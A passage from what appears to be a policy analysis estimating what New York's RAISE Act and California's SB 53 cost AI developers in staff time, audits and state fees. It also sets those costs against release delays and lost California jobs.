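| **New staff cost** | $40,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Audit | None | None | $500,000 |
| New York fee | $200,000 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | $240,000 | $700,000 | $3,500,000 |
| Share of $500M in revenue | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.7% |

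In the middle case, for example, 2,000 hours at $200 an hour cost $400,000. Half of that, $200,000, is new, and the $500,000 fee brings the total to $700,000.

Changing one assumption at a time in the middle case shows how much each one affects the estimate. The audit row counts the full cost of the audit as new, because a developer with a good framework may still never have hired an auditor.

| Assumption | Range tried | Incremental cost | Difference |
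|---|---|---|---|
| Share not already done | 0.2 to 1 | $580,000 to $900,000 | $320,000 |
| Hourly rate | $100 to $500 | $600,000 to $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Audit | None to $500,000 | $700,000 to $1,200,000 | $500,000 |
| New York fee | $200,000 to $2,000,000 | $400,000 to $2,200,000 | $1,800,000 |

The New York fee affects the result by far the most, partly because so little is known about it that the assumed range has to be wide. If DIGIT's budget were assumed to fall within a narrower range, from $1.2 million to $4.2 million, the fee would change the result by $500,000, the same as the audit. A published budget and formula would therefore improve the estimate more than any further work on hours.

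The fee is an even larger share of the added cost for a developer that already follows SB 53 and can reuse its California procedures. If only a tenth of the work is new, RAISE would add $40,000 in staff time at the middle rate plus the $500,000 fee, making the fee 93% of the total. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that developers consider asking New York for a less frequent schedule of internal-use summaries. That would save some staff time but hardly affect the fee.

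SB 53 has no fee. If its duties also took 2,000 hours, complying in California alone would cost $200,000 in the middle case. That figure would depend entirely on the hourly rate and the share of work already done, each of which can change it fivefold within the ranges used here.

The cases leave out penalties and any new testing or security work, which could cost far more than $3.5 million.

### Delays and departures

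Delaying a model's release could also cost a developer more than the paperwork does. The calculation below is hypothetical, since there is no evidence that either law has delayed a model.

The most expensive version of the paperwork costs $1.41 million. A one-week delay would cost more than that if the developer lost more than about $200,000 a day. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $9.6 million a week, so it would have to lose about 15% of a week's revenue to exceed the paperwork cost, and 36% to exceed the full $3.5 million in the high case. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, losing 0.7% of a week's revenue would be enough to exceed the paperwork cost.

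Many customers would keep paying for the older model during a delay, so the developer would lose only the extra sales that the new one would have brought. If the new model raised revenue by 10%, a week's delay would cost the smaller company about $960,000 in sales, which is less than the most expensive paperwork, and the larger company $19 million. These figures overstate the lost profit, because some of the sales would come later anyway and serving customers costs money.

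An estimate based on training costs gives a different result for the smaller company. Suppose a model cost $100 million in computing power and will be obsolete a year after its planned release date, even if it is released late. Each week of delay then wastes about $1.9 million, which is more than a year's paperwork costs. So for a company near the threshold, a week's delay and a year's paperwork could cost roughly the same, while for a much larger company the delay would probably cost more. The delay counts as a cost of the law only if the law causes it.

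Compliance spending can also be compared with the wages California would lose if companies left. At the average wage in Encina Advisors' report, $1.41 million pays for six or seven jobs. If six developers each spent that much on paperwork, the total of $8.4 million would equal the wages of 39 workers, or 0.035% of the 111,259 jobs Encina counted. If more jobs than that left the state, California would lose more in wages than those developers would spend on compliance. Developers pay for the paperwork, while a departure moves wages to another state and costs California the tax on them, about $650,000 a year for 39 workers.

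Encina's prediction of a far larger loss was based on uncertain liability under SB 1047, not on the hours needed for paperwork, so a low compliance cost doesn't refute it.
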